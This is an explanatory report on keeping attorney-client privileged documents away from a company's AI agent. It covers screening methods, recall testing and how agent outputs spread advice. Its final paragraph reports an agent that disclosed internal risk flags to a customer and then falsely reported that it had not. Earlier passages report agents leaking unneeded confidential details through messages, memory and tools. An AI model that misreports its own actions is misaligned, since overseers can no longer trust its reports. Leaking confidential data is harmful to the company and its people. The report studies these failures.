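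A good list of search terms can still catch most privileged documents. Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, used 8,715,165 documents from a real legal matter. Lawyers had already reviewed all of them and marked 536,788 as privileged. A list of more than 5,500 terms, including lawyers' email addresses and law firms' domains, reached 94.7% recall, missing about 28,000 privileged documents. Its precision was 20.4%, so about four in five of the 2.5 million documents it caught were not privileged. Nearly a third of the terms were almost useless, since fewer than 1% of the documents they caught were privileged, and together they appeared in about 1% of the privileged documents.

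The quality of a list depends on how well the company knows its own legal history. Gronvall and colleagues report that in another matter, a carefully vetted list omitted one law firm's name and so missed more than 100 privileged documents, which the team found with a trained model. This is only an anecdote, but the same could easily happen at a company that has changed law firms several times.

### Software trained on lawyers' decisions

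The model that found those documents was a classifier, a program that learns from examples. Lawyers label sample documents as privileged or not, and the program finds which words are more common in the privileged ones. It then scores every other document, and the screen holds back any that score above a threshold the company sets. Technology-assisted review (TAR) in litigation works this way. A classifier can catch a message that names no lawyer if its wording resembles other legal advice.

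In the matter with 8.7 million documents, a classifier trained on about 14,600 labeled documents was less than half as precise as the keyword list at about 95% recall when each was used alone. But it found 11,090 privileged documents that contained none of the list's 5,500 terms. To get them, lawyers would have had to read 89,687 more documents, about eight for each one they found. Even then, both methods would have missed about 17,000 privileged documents. A company that has the capacity for the extra reading should therefore run both and hold back whatever either one flags.

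Classifiers can also make keyword searches more precise. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review*, trained small neural networks on the words around terms such as "legal" and "counsel", after removing those terms from email footers. The table gives their results for documents containing "legal" in three real matters. The third is the matter with 8.7 million documents. Recall here counts only the privileged documents that contain "legal".

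| Matter | Privileged share of all documents | Precision of the word alone | Precision at 75% recall | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.0% | 29% | 92% | 82% |
| B | 3.6% | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| C | 6.2% | 36% | 88% | 76% |

Precision fell in every matter as the researchers raised the recall target. The drop is most serious in matter B, where at 90% recall about seven of every eight flagged documents were not privileged. Matter B is the closest of the three to the running example, in which only 2% of the documents are privileged.

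A classifier trained on one company's documents may be nearly useless on another's. Zhao, Ye and Yang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review*, trained the language model BERT on two matters from telecommunications and one from healthcare. On new documents from the same matter, it caught 82% and 21% of the privileged documents in the telecommunications matters and 74% in the healthcare one. The 21% came from the matter with the smallest share of privileged documents, 3.8%. When applied to the healthcare documents, the telecommunications models caught only about 1% of the privileged ones. With the threshold lowered until they caught 75%, about 20% of the documents they flagged were privileged, compared with 18% of the whole collection, so they did little better than random selection.

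This is a serious obstacle for an agent's screen. A company in litigation pays lawyers to label documents, but a company that only wants to connect an agent to its mailboxes usually has no labels. A ready-made model may have been trained on documents from a different industry. The BERT models also read only the first few hundred words of each document, so they could not have caught legal advice further down a long email thread.

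Attachments are hard to screen by any method. Suppose counsel asks a consultant to estimate the losses from supplier X's late deliveries to prepare for a possible lawsuit. The consultant's spreadsheet may well be work product, but it contains only dates and amounts, and the request is in the covering email. Once a colleague saves the spreadsheet in a project folder, nothing in the file shows why the consultant made it. The company could withhold every attachment to a privileged email, along with every copy stored elsewhere, but that would also block ordinary business records, such as a payments ledger that someone emailed to counsel.

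### How far lawyers agree with each other

The figures above are calculated as if the lawyers' decisions were always correct. If the lawyers overlooked a privileged document, the studies count it as not privileged, and a program that caught it would get a worse score. The size of this effect depends on how often lawyers disagree about privilege.

The main public evidence dates from 2010, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation of search technology that NIST organizes, included a privilege task called topic 304. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, describes the task. Two teams, one from the firms Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb and one from the review company Integreon, had to search 455,449 Enron emails and their attachments for every message that Enron could have withheld as privileged. A commercial review firm judged a sample of 6,766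 messages. The teams could appeal its judgments, and a senior litigator, Michael Roman Geske, made the final decisions.

The organizers estimated from the sample that about 20,200 of the messages (4.4%) were privileged. The two teams made five submissions, with recall between 7% and 72% and precision between 26% and 49%. The submission with the highest recall deliberately included anything that might be privileged, but it missed more than a quarter of the privileged messages. These scores are weak evidence of what a careful screen could do, because neither team put in as much effort as a real case would get. One read 1,500 documents to prepare and the other read 25.

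The review firm's judgments are more useful evidence. The firm judged 703 of the messages twice, and its two answers matched for 612 of them, or 87%. Most of those matches were easy, because most emails have nothing to do with lawyers. Of the 146 messages that the firm judged privileged at least once, it judged only 55, or 38%, privileged both times. The same person may sometimes have given both answers.

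Geske then ruled on 536 messages without seeing what the reviewers had decided, and he changed the result for 175, about a third. These were not typical messages, since the teams had appealed 237 of them and the firm had contradicted itself on another 76. He overruled the firm's recorded judgment on 37 of those 76, about half. He also checked 20 messages on which the firm's two answers had matched, and changed only two. His corrections went in both directions, so the number of privileged messages in the sample rose only from 933 to 941.

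Jyothi Vinjumur and Douglas Oard of the University of Maryland studied this collection for several years. *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection* (2014), which they wrote with Jiaul Paik, found that reviewers' disagreements with the senior litigator caused more error than judging only a sample of the documents. A company can reduce sampling error by having the same reviewers check more documents, but this doesn't reduce the error from disagreement. Vinjumur therefore tested classifiers only against the litigator's own decisions.

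Who labels the training documents seems to matter less. In *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur trained some classifiers on the litigator's labels and others on the reviewers' labels for the same messages, and got comparable results. Each training set had only 279 messages, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. If the finding holds, a legal department can have junior staff label the training documents and save its senior lawyers for labeling the test documents.

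Software can also help human reviewers find more privileged documents. In the dissertation, six legal professionals reviewed emails with and without automatic notes identifying the people involved and the words that suggested legal advice. Their recall was significantly higher with the notes, and they took about as long.

The basis of comparison also affects results for newer tools. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) found that a generative tool's apparent lead over older software essentially disappeared once human reviewers had the same role in both processes. The study covered identifying documents that a party must hand over, not identifying privileged ones.

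### Language models that work from a definition

A language model can screen for privileged documents without labeled examples. The company writes down what counts as privileged, supplies the names of its lawyers, and asks the model to classify each document and give a reason. A capable model can probably recognize that "we'd probably lose because we missed the notice date" repeats legal advice, even though it contains none of the usual keywords. It still can't tell from the text whether an outsider included on the email was there to help counsel.

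Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) shows how much work language-model screening leaves for people. The law firm used Relativity's aiR for Privilege, a language-model tool, on roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. Before the tool could run, a lawyer spent close to two weeks working out whether each lawyer, law firm and third party in the documents was on the client's side. The tool then sorted the documents into categories, including messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer, and borderline cases. Name lists and keywords misclassify these kinds of documents, and people still had to read many of them. Arnold & Porter estimates that the tool cost about 75% less than having contract lawyers read everything, but it gives no error rates.

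Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* (2026) says the company designed its tool to favor recall. Companies should want an agent's screen to do the same, though this also means more ordinary documents to sort through.

Few error rates have been published for language models on attorney-client privilege, and vendors produced most of them. Relativity's *Fortune 100 Telecom Company Cuts Review Time by 80%* reports 99% recall and 91% precision on 93,000 documents. It also reports that the tool caught more than 5,000 privileged documents that human reviewers had missed, over 5% of the whole set. That may be true, but after TREC it is fair to ask who decided that the tool was right and the reviewers were wrong. Reed Smith's *A better way to identify potentially privileged documents* reports that an AI product from Text IQ found 99.9% of the privileged documents in a real lawsuit, including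 50 that a word search had missed. Lawyers read all the documents to confirm this, so the evidence is somewhat better, though it still comes from one case.

Comparisons have not shown how accurately models identify privileged documents. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* covers several comparisons from 2026. One vendor, DecoverAI, tested only whether documents were relevant to a request, although its paper's title includes "privilege." Another company, Percipient, gave ten model variants a 78-document review task that included privilege decisions. Nine scored within eight points of each other, but Percipient did not report precision and recall for the privilege decisions alone.

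On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services launched legal tools for Quick, its AI workspace, and told the trade press that teams could use them to assess privilege. *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026) points out that neither Amazon nor Epiq, a litigation-support company that connected its own platform, gave an accuracy or error rate for this work. Amazon says that lawyers keep control of the decision. This offers some reassurance in a lawsuit, where a lawyer signs off on what goes to the other side, but when software screens documents for an agent, nobody looks at most of the documents it passes.

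A more open test, from May 2026, concerns a different privilege, deliberative process, which lets U.S. government agencies withhold internal discussion that came before a decision. In *To Redact, or not to Redact*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tried to detect privileged text with Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a company could keep it on its own premises. The model labeled 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers, and 29% of the sentences were deliberative.

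Given the question alone, the model caught 46% of the deliberative sentences with 71% precision. When prompted to reason in steps and shown five examples of the kind it had got wrong, it caught 80% with 54% precision. When other copies of the model checked its first answer instead, it caught 40% with 77% precision. Depending on the setup, the model therefore missed between 20% and 60% of the deliberative sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, caught 81% with 55% precision from the question alone, so the small model nearly matched it when given careful instructions.

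These precision figures would not carry over to a company's files, because so few of those files are privileged. At its best recall, the small model wrongly flagged about 27% of the ordinary sentences. At that rate it would hold back about 265,000 of the company's 980,000 ordinary documents, and its precision would drop to about 6%. A real screen should do much better, since most business files look nothing like policy advice and a whole document gives more context than one sentence. But a buyer should ask what share of a vendor's test documents was privileged, because a product tested on a set where half the documents were privileged will look far more precise than it will be in a company's inboxes.

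### Sending doubtful documents to a lawyer

A screen that sends only doubtful documents to a lawyer needs a sign of doubt, such as a score close to the threshold or different results from a keyword list and a model.

Another sign that a classification may be wrong is that the model gives different answers when asked the same question several times. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation. An agent built on GPT-4o, a much older and weaker OpenAI model than today's, classified each document ten times, and the system sent a document to a lawyer if the answers varied too much. Working alone, the agent had 74% recall and 81% precision. Recall rose to 88% and precision to 91% when the system sent 24% of the documents to lawyers, and to 92% and 94% when it sent 48%. Lawyers who read everything reached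 96% recall and 97% precision.

The researchers constructed the 5,000 documents for the test. Real mailboxes contain half-finished replies, private abbreviations and long threads on several subjects, so a screen will probably do worse on them. Two lawyers supplied the correct answers, but the researchers did not measure how often they agreed. The paper also reports that the agent working alone wrongly cleared 8.3% of the privileged documents, but the agent's 74% recall implies 26%. It is believable that misses fall when a lawyer spends more time on the review, but the percentages do not predict the results at any real company.

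The share of documents sent to lawyers is also a problem. If the company in the running example sent 24% of its documents to a lawyer, the lawyer would have 240,000 to read, which would take about two years at one a minute. The real share should be lower, because any model would classify most invoices and canteen menus without referring them to a lawyer.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly also cannot catch a message that it misreads the same way all ten times. A simple rule gives a more independent check, as it does when a screen and an agent share a model. For example, the screen could send a lawyer any message that the model clears but that mentions a dispute's code name or the opponent in an ongoing lawsuit.

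### How cautious to make the screen

The company can usually make its screen stricter or more relaxed, whatever method it uses. The table shows three settings for the running example. The recall and precision figures are assumptions, but published results show the same pattern.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Held back | Held back wrongly | Privileged documents passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
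| Relaxed | 70% | 70% | 20,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 40% | 45,000 | 27,000 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 95,000 | 76,000 | 1,000 |

Moving from the relaxed setting to the middle one keeps 4,000 more privileged documents from the agent, but its users also lose access through it to 21,000 more ordinary documents, about five for each privileged one. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one keeps out only 1,000 more privileged documents and blocks 49,000 more ordinary ones, or 49 for each.

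At the middle setting, the screen holds back 2.8% of the company's ordinary documents. If the losses were spread evenly, more than half of all requests that needed 30 documents would lose at least one. In practice the losses will cluster, because the ordinary documents that look privileged are mostly contracts, formal notices, complaints and emails with counsel copied in. The purchasing manager's question about supplier X may lose the contract itself, while a question about the canteen will lose nothing. If an amendment to the delivery dates is in quarantine, the agent may give her the old dates with no sign that anything is wrong.

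A standing notice that the agent doesn't see legal documents would not help her much, since she would not think of a delivery schedule as one. If such errors are common, staff will stop trusting the agent, and some may paste files into a consumer chatbot instead. The judge in *Heppner* held that doing so gave up the privilege.

Someone also has to release the documents that the screen held back by mistake. At one document a minute, a lawyer would need more than four months to review 45,000 documents. The work may take longer, since Vinjumur cites a large review in which 225 lawyers averaged 14.8 documents an hour each, though they were also judging relevance. At that pace, one lawyer would need about a year and a half. Leaving most documents in quarantine and reviewing only those that staff request would take less of lawyers' time.

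Litigation tools may be set for higher precision than an agent's screen needs. According to ComplexDiscovery, DecoverAI advises lawyers not to use a model with precision below 75% for privilege unless they check every document it flags. That makes sense in a lawsuit, where a party that withholds too much faces challenges from its opponent and sometimes requests for sanctions. Screening documents for an agent doesn't involve claiming privilege in court, so the company can accept much lower precision if its staff can manage without the agent reading some unprivileged documents.

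The right setting also depends on what the agent can do. If an agent only answers employees' questions, the company rarely loses privilege over a memo that the screen misses. An agent that can email suppliers could send the same memo to an opponent, so it should have the strict setting or no access to files on live disputes. The company could use the strict setting for the folders and inboxes of people involved in a dispute and the relaxed setting for the rest.

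Closing the legal department's own stores first leaves the screen only 5,000 privileged documents to catch. If it still caught 90% of these, it would miss 500 instead of 2,000. It would still wrongly hold back the same 27,000 ordinary documents, so its precision would fall from 40% to 14% although the screen had not changed. It would probably catch less than 90%, because these documents are harder to recognize.

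## Testing a screen before and after it goes live

The 90% recall in the running example is an assumption. A company with a real screen has to measure its recall, because its lawyers' confidence is a poor substitute. In a 1985 experiment, Blair and Maron asked lawyers defending a real lawsuit to search a collection until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. The same lawyers then judged a sample of the documents their searches had not retrieved, which indicated that they had found only about 20% of the relevant ones (Oard and Webber, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, 2013).

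### How litigation checks a review

Lawyers usually test technology-assisted review at two points. The first test uses a control set, a random sample of the whole collection that a senior lawyer sorts by hand. The team doesn't train or adjust the software with these documents, so it can fairly compare the software's decisions with the lawyer's.

A control set measures recall poorly when the documents of interest are rare. A set of 2,399 documents from the running example's million would contain about 48 privileged ones. If the screen caught 43 of them, its measured recall would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 77% to 97%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value for at least 95 of every 100 samples.) Once the company has closed the legal department's stores to the agent, a set of the same size would contain only about 12 privileged documents. Even a screen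 that caught all 12 might have a true recall as low as 78%.

Many litigation protocols use a sample of 2,399 documents. Oard and Webber explain that this is the largest sample needed to estimate a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence. That margin is far too wide for estimating a screen's misses, because 2% of the 955,000 documents the screen passed is 19,100, nearly as many as all the company's privileged documents.

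The second test comes after the review and checks what it left out. A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chicken prices in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out the steps. A party that used the software had to draw 3,000 documents at random: 500 that the review had found relevant, 500 that a person had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded without anyone reading them. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group any document came from. The opponent received a table of the results and a copy of every relevant, unprivileged document that the review had missed. If the review had missed too many important documents, it continued, and the parties might have to repeat the test.

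The order says a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. A company should use the order's blind sample but set a higher target, because at 75% recall the screen in the running example would pass 5,000 privileged documents. A lawsuit can often do without a relevant document that repeats others, but a single memo on settlement terms can do serious damage if an agent sends it to supplier X. The order also calls for assessing how new and how important the missed documents are. A company should do the same, since missing ten emails that ask counsel for a meeting matters less than missing that memo.

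### What a clean sample proves

The elusion rate is the share of passed documents that are in fact privileged. To estimate it, a lawyer reads a random sample of the passed documents and counts the privileged ones. If the screen passed N documents and the lawyer finds r privileged ones in a sample of n, then:

- elusion rate ≈ r ÷ n
- privileged documents missed ≈ N × r ÷ n
- recall ≈ documents caught ÷ (documents caught + documents missed)

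To estimate how many privileged documents a screen misses, a legal department has to sample the documents the screen passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that checking any number of the documents a filter selected cannot establish an upper limit on how many it missed. Reviewing everything in quarantine therefore measures the screen's precision but not how many privileged documents it let through.

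In the running example, 2,000 of the 955,000 passed documents are privileged, an elusion rate of 0.21%. A sample of 1,500 should therefore contain about three of them, but it could easily contain one or five by chance. The table shows what the company could conclude from different results. The upper limits hold with 95% confidence, and the recall column is based on the assumption that lawyers have confirmed the 18,000 privileged documents in quarantine.

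| Privileged documents in a sample of 1,500 | Best estimate of misses | Misses could be as high as | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,900 | 90% |
| 1 | 640 | 3,000 | 86% |
| 2 | 1,270 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 3 | 1,910 | 4,900 | 78% |

The first row follows from the "rule of three". If the elusion rate is p, the chance that n random documents are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if a lawyer finds no privileged documents in a random sample of n, the company can say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below about 3/n. For 1,500 documents, that limit is 0.2%, or about 1,900 misses.

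A clean sample is weaker evidence once the easy documents are gone. With legal's own stores closed, a screen that missed 500 of the remaining 5,000 privileged documents would still produce a clean sample of 1,500 about 45% of the time. That sample would also be consistent with about 1,900 misses, which, with 4,500 documents caught, is a recall of only 70%.

Suppose the company wants to show that the screen missed fewer than 100 documents. That is an elusion rate of about 0.0105%, and by the rule of three, the company would need a sample of about 28,650 documents with no privileged ones in it. Reading them at one a minute would take a lawyer about three months. The screen would also have to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If it had missed 50 documents, there would be only about a 22% chance of finding none in the sample.

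Choosing documents more cleverly does not get around this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the work grows in proportion to the number of passed documents divided by the number of misses the company will tolerate. In this example, any test that is wrong at most 5% of the time and passes a perfect screen at least 95% of the time needs about 8,600 documents on average. A company can therefore find out with little work that its screen is bad, but proving that it is very good takes so much work that few will try. Most companies would do better to keep the agent away from the riskiest material altogether.

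### When the checker is wrong

These calculations assume that the lawyer reading the sample makes no mistakes. When reviewers disagreed about privilege in the TREC experiments, it was hard to tell whether they were careless or the documents were unclear. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) attribute disagreements about relevance to carelessness. They re-read a sample of the documents on which senior lawyers had overruled the first reviewers in TREC's 2009 exercise. The first reviewer had plainly been wrong in nearly 90% of cases, and only about 5% of the documents were open to argument.

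Senior lawyers make mistakes too. Grossman, the senior lawyer for one of the topics, judged ten of her documents again without seeing her earlier decisions. She firmly repeated her decision on five. Cormack had chosen these documents because he doubted her decisions or found them arguable, so they were harder than most.

A checker who misses privileged documents makes the screen look better than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit on misses by the share of privileged documents the checker is sure to recognize. If that share is 80%, the limit for a clean sample of 1,500 rises from 1,900 to about 2,400.

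False alarms have a larger effect. If the checker wrongly marks 1% of ordinary documents as privileged, a sample of 1,500 will contain about 15 false hits on top of the three real ones, and the company would estimate 11,500 misses when the true number is 2,000. Oard and Webber warn against assuming that errors in the two directions cancel out. They can't cancel out here because ordinary documents outnumber privileged ones by more than 450 to 1.

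A second lawyer can find the false alarms in minutes by reading the 18 flagged documents. Missed documents are harder to find because they could be anywhere in the other 1,482. The company can instead test the checker by mixing in documents whose status a senior lawyer has already settled. If the checker recognizes 45 of 50 known privileged documents, it probably catches at least 80% of privileged documents like them. The 50 should come from business inboxes and project folders, since formal memos from the legal department are too easy to recognize.

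### From documents to tasks

Managers can use the elusion rate to estimate how often an agent will read a privileged document during a task. If the agent reads k documents at random and the elusion rate is e, the chance that at least one is privileged is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. At an elusion rate of 0.21%, an agent that reads 40 documents per task would read at least one privileged document in about 8% of tasks. Without the screen, the figure would be about 55%.

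The same formula gives the elusion rate needed to meet a target. To keep the figure to 1% of such tasks, the elusion rate can be at most about 0.025%, or roughly 240 misses. For a sample to support that rate, a lawyer would have to read about 12,000 passed documents and find no privileged ones.

But real searches cluster around disputes. Suppose the project folder for supplier X holds 400 of the passed documents, and ten of them repeat counsel's advice. A task that reads 40 documents from this folder has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one of the ten. A random sample of 1,500 from all the passed documents would probably include none from this folder. The risk for tasks like this one is therefore much higher than 8%.

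The sample should therefore follow what the agent retrieves. Once the agent is running, the log records which documents each task opened and which passages each search returned. The company can draw tasks at random and have a lawyer read everything that went into the agent's context. If 300 tasks contain nothing privileged, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 1% for the share of similar tasks that would. If each task uses 40 documents, the lawyer would have up to 12,000 to read, but fewer in practice, because popular files will recur and need reading only once.

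Before launch there is no log of the agent's searches, so the company can take questions that staff have already typed into its ordinary search tool and run them against the index of cleared documents without connecting a language model. A lawyer then reads the results, and no text reaches a vendor. An agent words its searches differently from a person, so the company should repeat the test with the agent's real logs a few weeks after launch.

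Even a random sample of tasks will contain mostly harmless ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe how to sample some groups more heavily and still get a valid limit for the whole. Suppose 20,000 of the passed documents belong to people and projects involved in live disputes. A random sample of 1,500 would include about 31 of them. If the lawyer instead reads 750 documents from this group and 750 from the rest and finds no privileged ones, the company can be 95% confident that the dispute group contains fewer than about 100 of them. The limit for the other 935,000 rises to about 4,600. For most companies this is worthwhile, because a privileged document that no task ever opens does little harm. But staff will eventually ask about something new, so the company should keep sampling the rest.

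### Comparing two tools fairly

A company choosing a screen will see test results from vendors, and even results reported in good faith can mislead. The law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's generative tool, aiR for Review, with an established process using Relativity's older machine-learning software. Redgrave reported 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision for the generative tool, against 64.4% and 39.2% for the older process. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman reanalyzed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (October 2026).

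The two recall figures measured different procedures. In the established process, a document counted as found only if the software ranked it highly and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was relevant, while the generative tool's choices counted without anyone checking them. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that Redgrave's expert considered relevant, so no software could have raised the established process's recall much above 66%.

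When the contract lawyers made the final decisions in both processes, the older software reached 64% recall and the generative tool 59.5%. Without a human check in either process, the older software reached 97.2% and the generative tool 88%. The 97.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because the older software had sent the reviewers about three quarters of the 45,004 documents. The paper also reports that an older method, trained on the contract lawyers' decisions about 2,000 documents, roughly matched the generative tool. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they are not neutral, but Redgrave gave them the data, and the objection to the original comparison does not depend on this result.

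The study tested for relevance, not privilege, in a single legal matter about opioids, and its recall figures rest on 73 relevant documents. Its lesson for a buyer is that a vendor's figure for software and lawyers working together doesn't describe how a screen will perform on its own.

### A test without an opponent

Litigation tests depend partly on an opponent who wants to find fault. In the chicken case, the other side could study and dispute the results, and the special master, an expert helping the judge, would settle any disagreement. Even so, *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes the opponent as searching blind, because it has never seen the collection. A company testing its own screen has no such opponent, and the team that built the screen wants it to pass.

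A company also can't simply buy a certified tool. According to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, as of January 2021 no recognized body certified software or testing methods even for ordinary litigation review. The company therefore has to find its own people to challenge the screen. Outside counsel or internal auditors can draw the sample and judge it blind, and the general counsel can put the sample size and pass mark in writing before anyone opens a document.

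The written pass mark matters because people are tempted to reuse a test. Suppose a lawyer finds three privileged documents in the sample, and the technical team adds the missing names to the screen's list. If the team runs the new screen on the same 1,500 documents, it will catch all three, but the result won't show how many other privileged documents the screen still misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample after any redesign that drew on the old one. The team can still use the old sample to build the next version.

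A company can choose how cautious to make the screen without reading a large sample for every setting. It fixes its target, tests the strictest setting first, and loosens the screen one step at a time until a setting fails. It then uses the last setting that passed. This works only if each stricter setting holds back everything that the looser ones do. A company that wants valid limits for ten settings at once needs stronger evidence for each. To show an elusion rate below 1%, it needs 528 clean documents per setting instead of 299.

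### When to test again

One test can be enough for a litigation review because its collection is fixed, but an agent's collection keeps gaining documents that the test before launch did not sample. If staff produce 2,000 documents each working day and the elusion rate stays at 0.21%, about four new privileged documents will reach the agent each day, or about 1,000 a year.

Having a lawyer read a small sample of passed documents each month helps. If the lawyer reads 300 and finds none that are privileged, the share of privileged documents among all those passed that month is probably below 1%. Twelve clean months make 3,600 documents and lower that limit to about 0.08%, but only if nothing important changed during the year. If the screen got worse in November, the ten good months before it would hide the decline in the yearly figure.

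Some changes should prompt a new test at once.

| What changed | What may go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, in the screen or the agent | The screen decides differently, or the agent searches differently and opens other documents | Known privileged documents first, then a fresh sample of passed documents and of agent tasks |
| New source, such as chat or meeting transcripts | The screen meets a kind of document that no earlier sample included | At least 300 passed documents from that source, before the agent can open it |
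| New matter | The lists lack its code name, opponent and consultants, while staff start asking about it | Screen the files of everyone involved again, then sample what passes |
| New counsel | The lists lack the new lawyers' names and web domain | Search already cleared documents for those names, back to the first contact |

For the first row, the company needs a saved set of documents it knows are privileged, including any the screen has missed before. Running the screen on this set costs almost nothing, so the company can do it every night alongside the planted-document tests, in case a vendor has changed a model without notice. The set should include altered copies, such as ones with the lawyer's name removed, the text retyped as a chat message, or errors from bad scanning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out limits for this kind of test too, but they hold only for the kinds of alteration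 the company tried. Passing the test shows only that the screen has not become worse in the ways the company thought of. The company still needs the fresh sample, because the technical team has probably tuned the screen on the saved documents.

The technical team will know about a new model or source, but it may hear about a new lawsuit or law firm months late, because lawyers keep disputes quiet. The legal department should tell the team about each new matter and each new firm as part of opening the file. Waiting for accounts payable to register the firm would be too late, because the firm has usually been giving advice for weeks before its first invoice arrives.

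During a retest, the company can run the old and new versions of the screen together and hold back any document that either one flags. Staff will lose access to a larger number of ordinary documents for a few days, but the agent will see no more than it did before the change.

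## Stopping privileged content from spreading once an agent has read it

In the running example, even a good screen would let through several hundred privileged documents, many of them in folders about ongoing disputes. The purchasing manager's agent will eventually read one. The harm then depends on where the text goes next, and the company can control much of that.

### The copies that one reading makes

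When an agent reads an email from counsel, the advice can end up in at least seven places.

| Copy | What it may hold | How it spreads further |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The whole email | The model draws on it for everything else it writes in the session |
| Summary | The advice in new words, among ordinary business facts | The user forwards it or files it |
| Saved memory | A note such as "would settle for $400,000" | It returns in later sessions on other subjects |
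| Search index | Passages from the summary, with their embeddings | Colleagues' searches find it |
| Log | Requests, retrieved text, the model's reasoning, answers | Support staff and their tools read it |
| Message to another agent | Often the full background to a task | The other agent has its own memory, logs and tools |
| Outgoing email or web search | Whatever the agent put into it | Nobody can call it back |

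An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that software can match a question to text that uses different words. Search indexes usually store it beside the passage. If the agent saves its summary in a project folder, the next index update adds it, and a colleague's question may retrieve it.

An agent can also leak privileged content through its web searches, which are easy to overlook. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests whether an outsider can infer the contents of company documents from the queries of agents that research a question using both those documents and outside sources. For example, a search for "missed notice deadline late delivery settlement" would reveal a good part of counsel's memo.

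El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured several of these copies. They wrote 1,000 fictional tasks, 250 of them legal. A typical task came with 29 confidential details, and the agent needed only three of them. Five language models, all about two years old now, did each task first as a single agent and then as a pair, with one agent delegating work to the other. The researchers counted a leak whenever a detail the task did not require turned up.

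When the agents worked in pairs, they leaked information in the final answer in 27% of runs, in the shared memory in 47%, and in messages to each other in 69%. In 42% of runs, a message or the memory contained a leak but the final answer did not, so checking only the answers would have missed it. In a smaller sample, the agents sent unneeded details to outside tools in 62% to 86% of runs, depending on the model, and logs contained such details even more often.

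This is a strict standard, because a message between two agents inside one company does not by itself endanger privilege. The leak rates are also uncertain, since without any attacker, messages between agents leaked in about 30% of runs in one of the paper's tests and 69% in another. The finding that messages leak more than final answers is more believable, because it held for all five models.

Filtering only the final answer is not enough. In one test, a filter on answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but had no effect on leaks in messages and memory. A prototype that also masked confidential details in messages and memory cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The prototype had a list of the details to mask, but a company has no such list of the sentences that contain legal advice.

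### Why a summary needs the same protection as the advice

Privilege protects what counsel and the client told each other, not a particular file. If the advice lost protection whenever someone reworded it, an opponent could ask for the summary instead of the memo. This is why the magistrate judge in *Korf* worried about messages in which other staff passed on legal advice, and why summaries count as copies under the Kansas form for protective orders. No court has yet ruled on a summary that an agent wrote from counsel's memo, but the same reasoning should apply.

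Usually only part of a summary is protected. In the purchasing manager's summary, the paragraphs on orders and invoices contain business facts, and only the sentence about the weak claim and the $400,000 repeats legal advice. If the supplier later demands the summary in a lawsuit, the company may have to hand it over with that sentence blacked out, which requires someone to know where the sentence came from.

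When an agent's summary of a privileged document has no lawyer's name, heading or legal vocabulary, screening it as a new file is likely to miss the privileged content. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by type and found that 184 were paraphrases. In their tests, software that looked for exact strings and known formats found only 18% of leaks. Adding a language model that compared each text with the protected details raised this to 93%, with false alarms on about 5% of harmless passages.

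### Whether agents can judge what to share

A capable agent might recognize legal advice and keep it from the wrong people. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested a similar ability. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents twelve routine tasks with no attacker involved. In one task, the agent had to schedule a meeting with a partner company and send a recap of the previous meeting. The notes included a reminder to decide whether to sue that partner for breach of contract. The agent had to send the reminder to its three colleagues but not to the two outsiders.

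Across all the tasks, agents made no data-handling mistakes in 36.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and which institute ran the test. The best agent made no mistakes in 60 runs of the Singapore tasks, which included the meeting, when Singapore's institute ran them. On the Korean tasks, it made at least one mistake in 40% to 47% of runs, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will do on another.

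In a refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then told the customer about them and reported that it had not. A company that wants to know what its agent disclosed has to check the messages the agent sent, because the agent's own report may be false.

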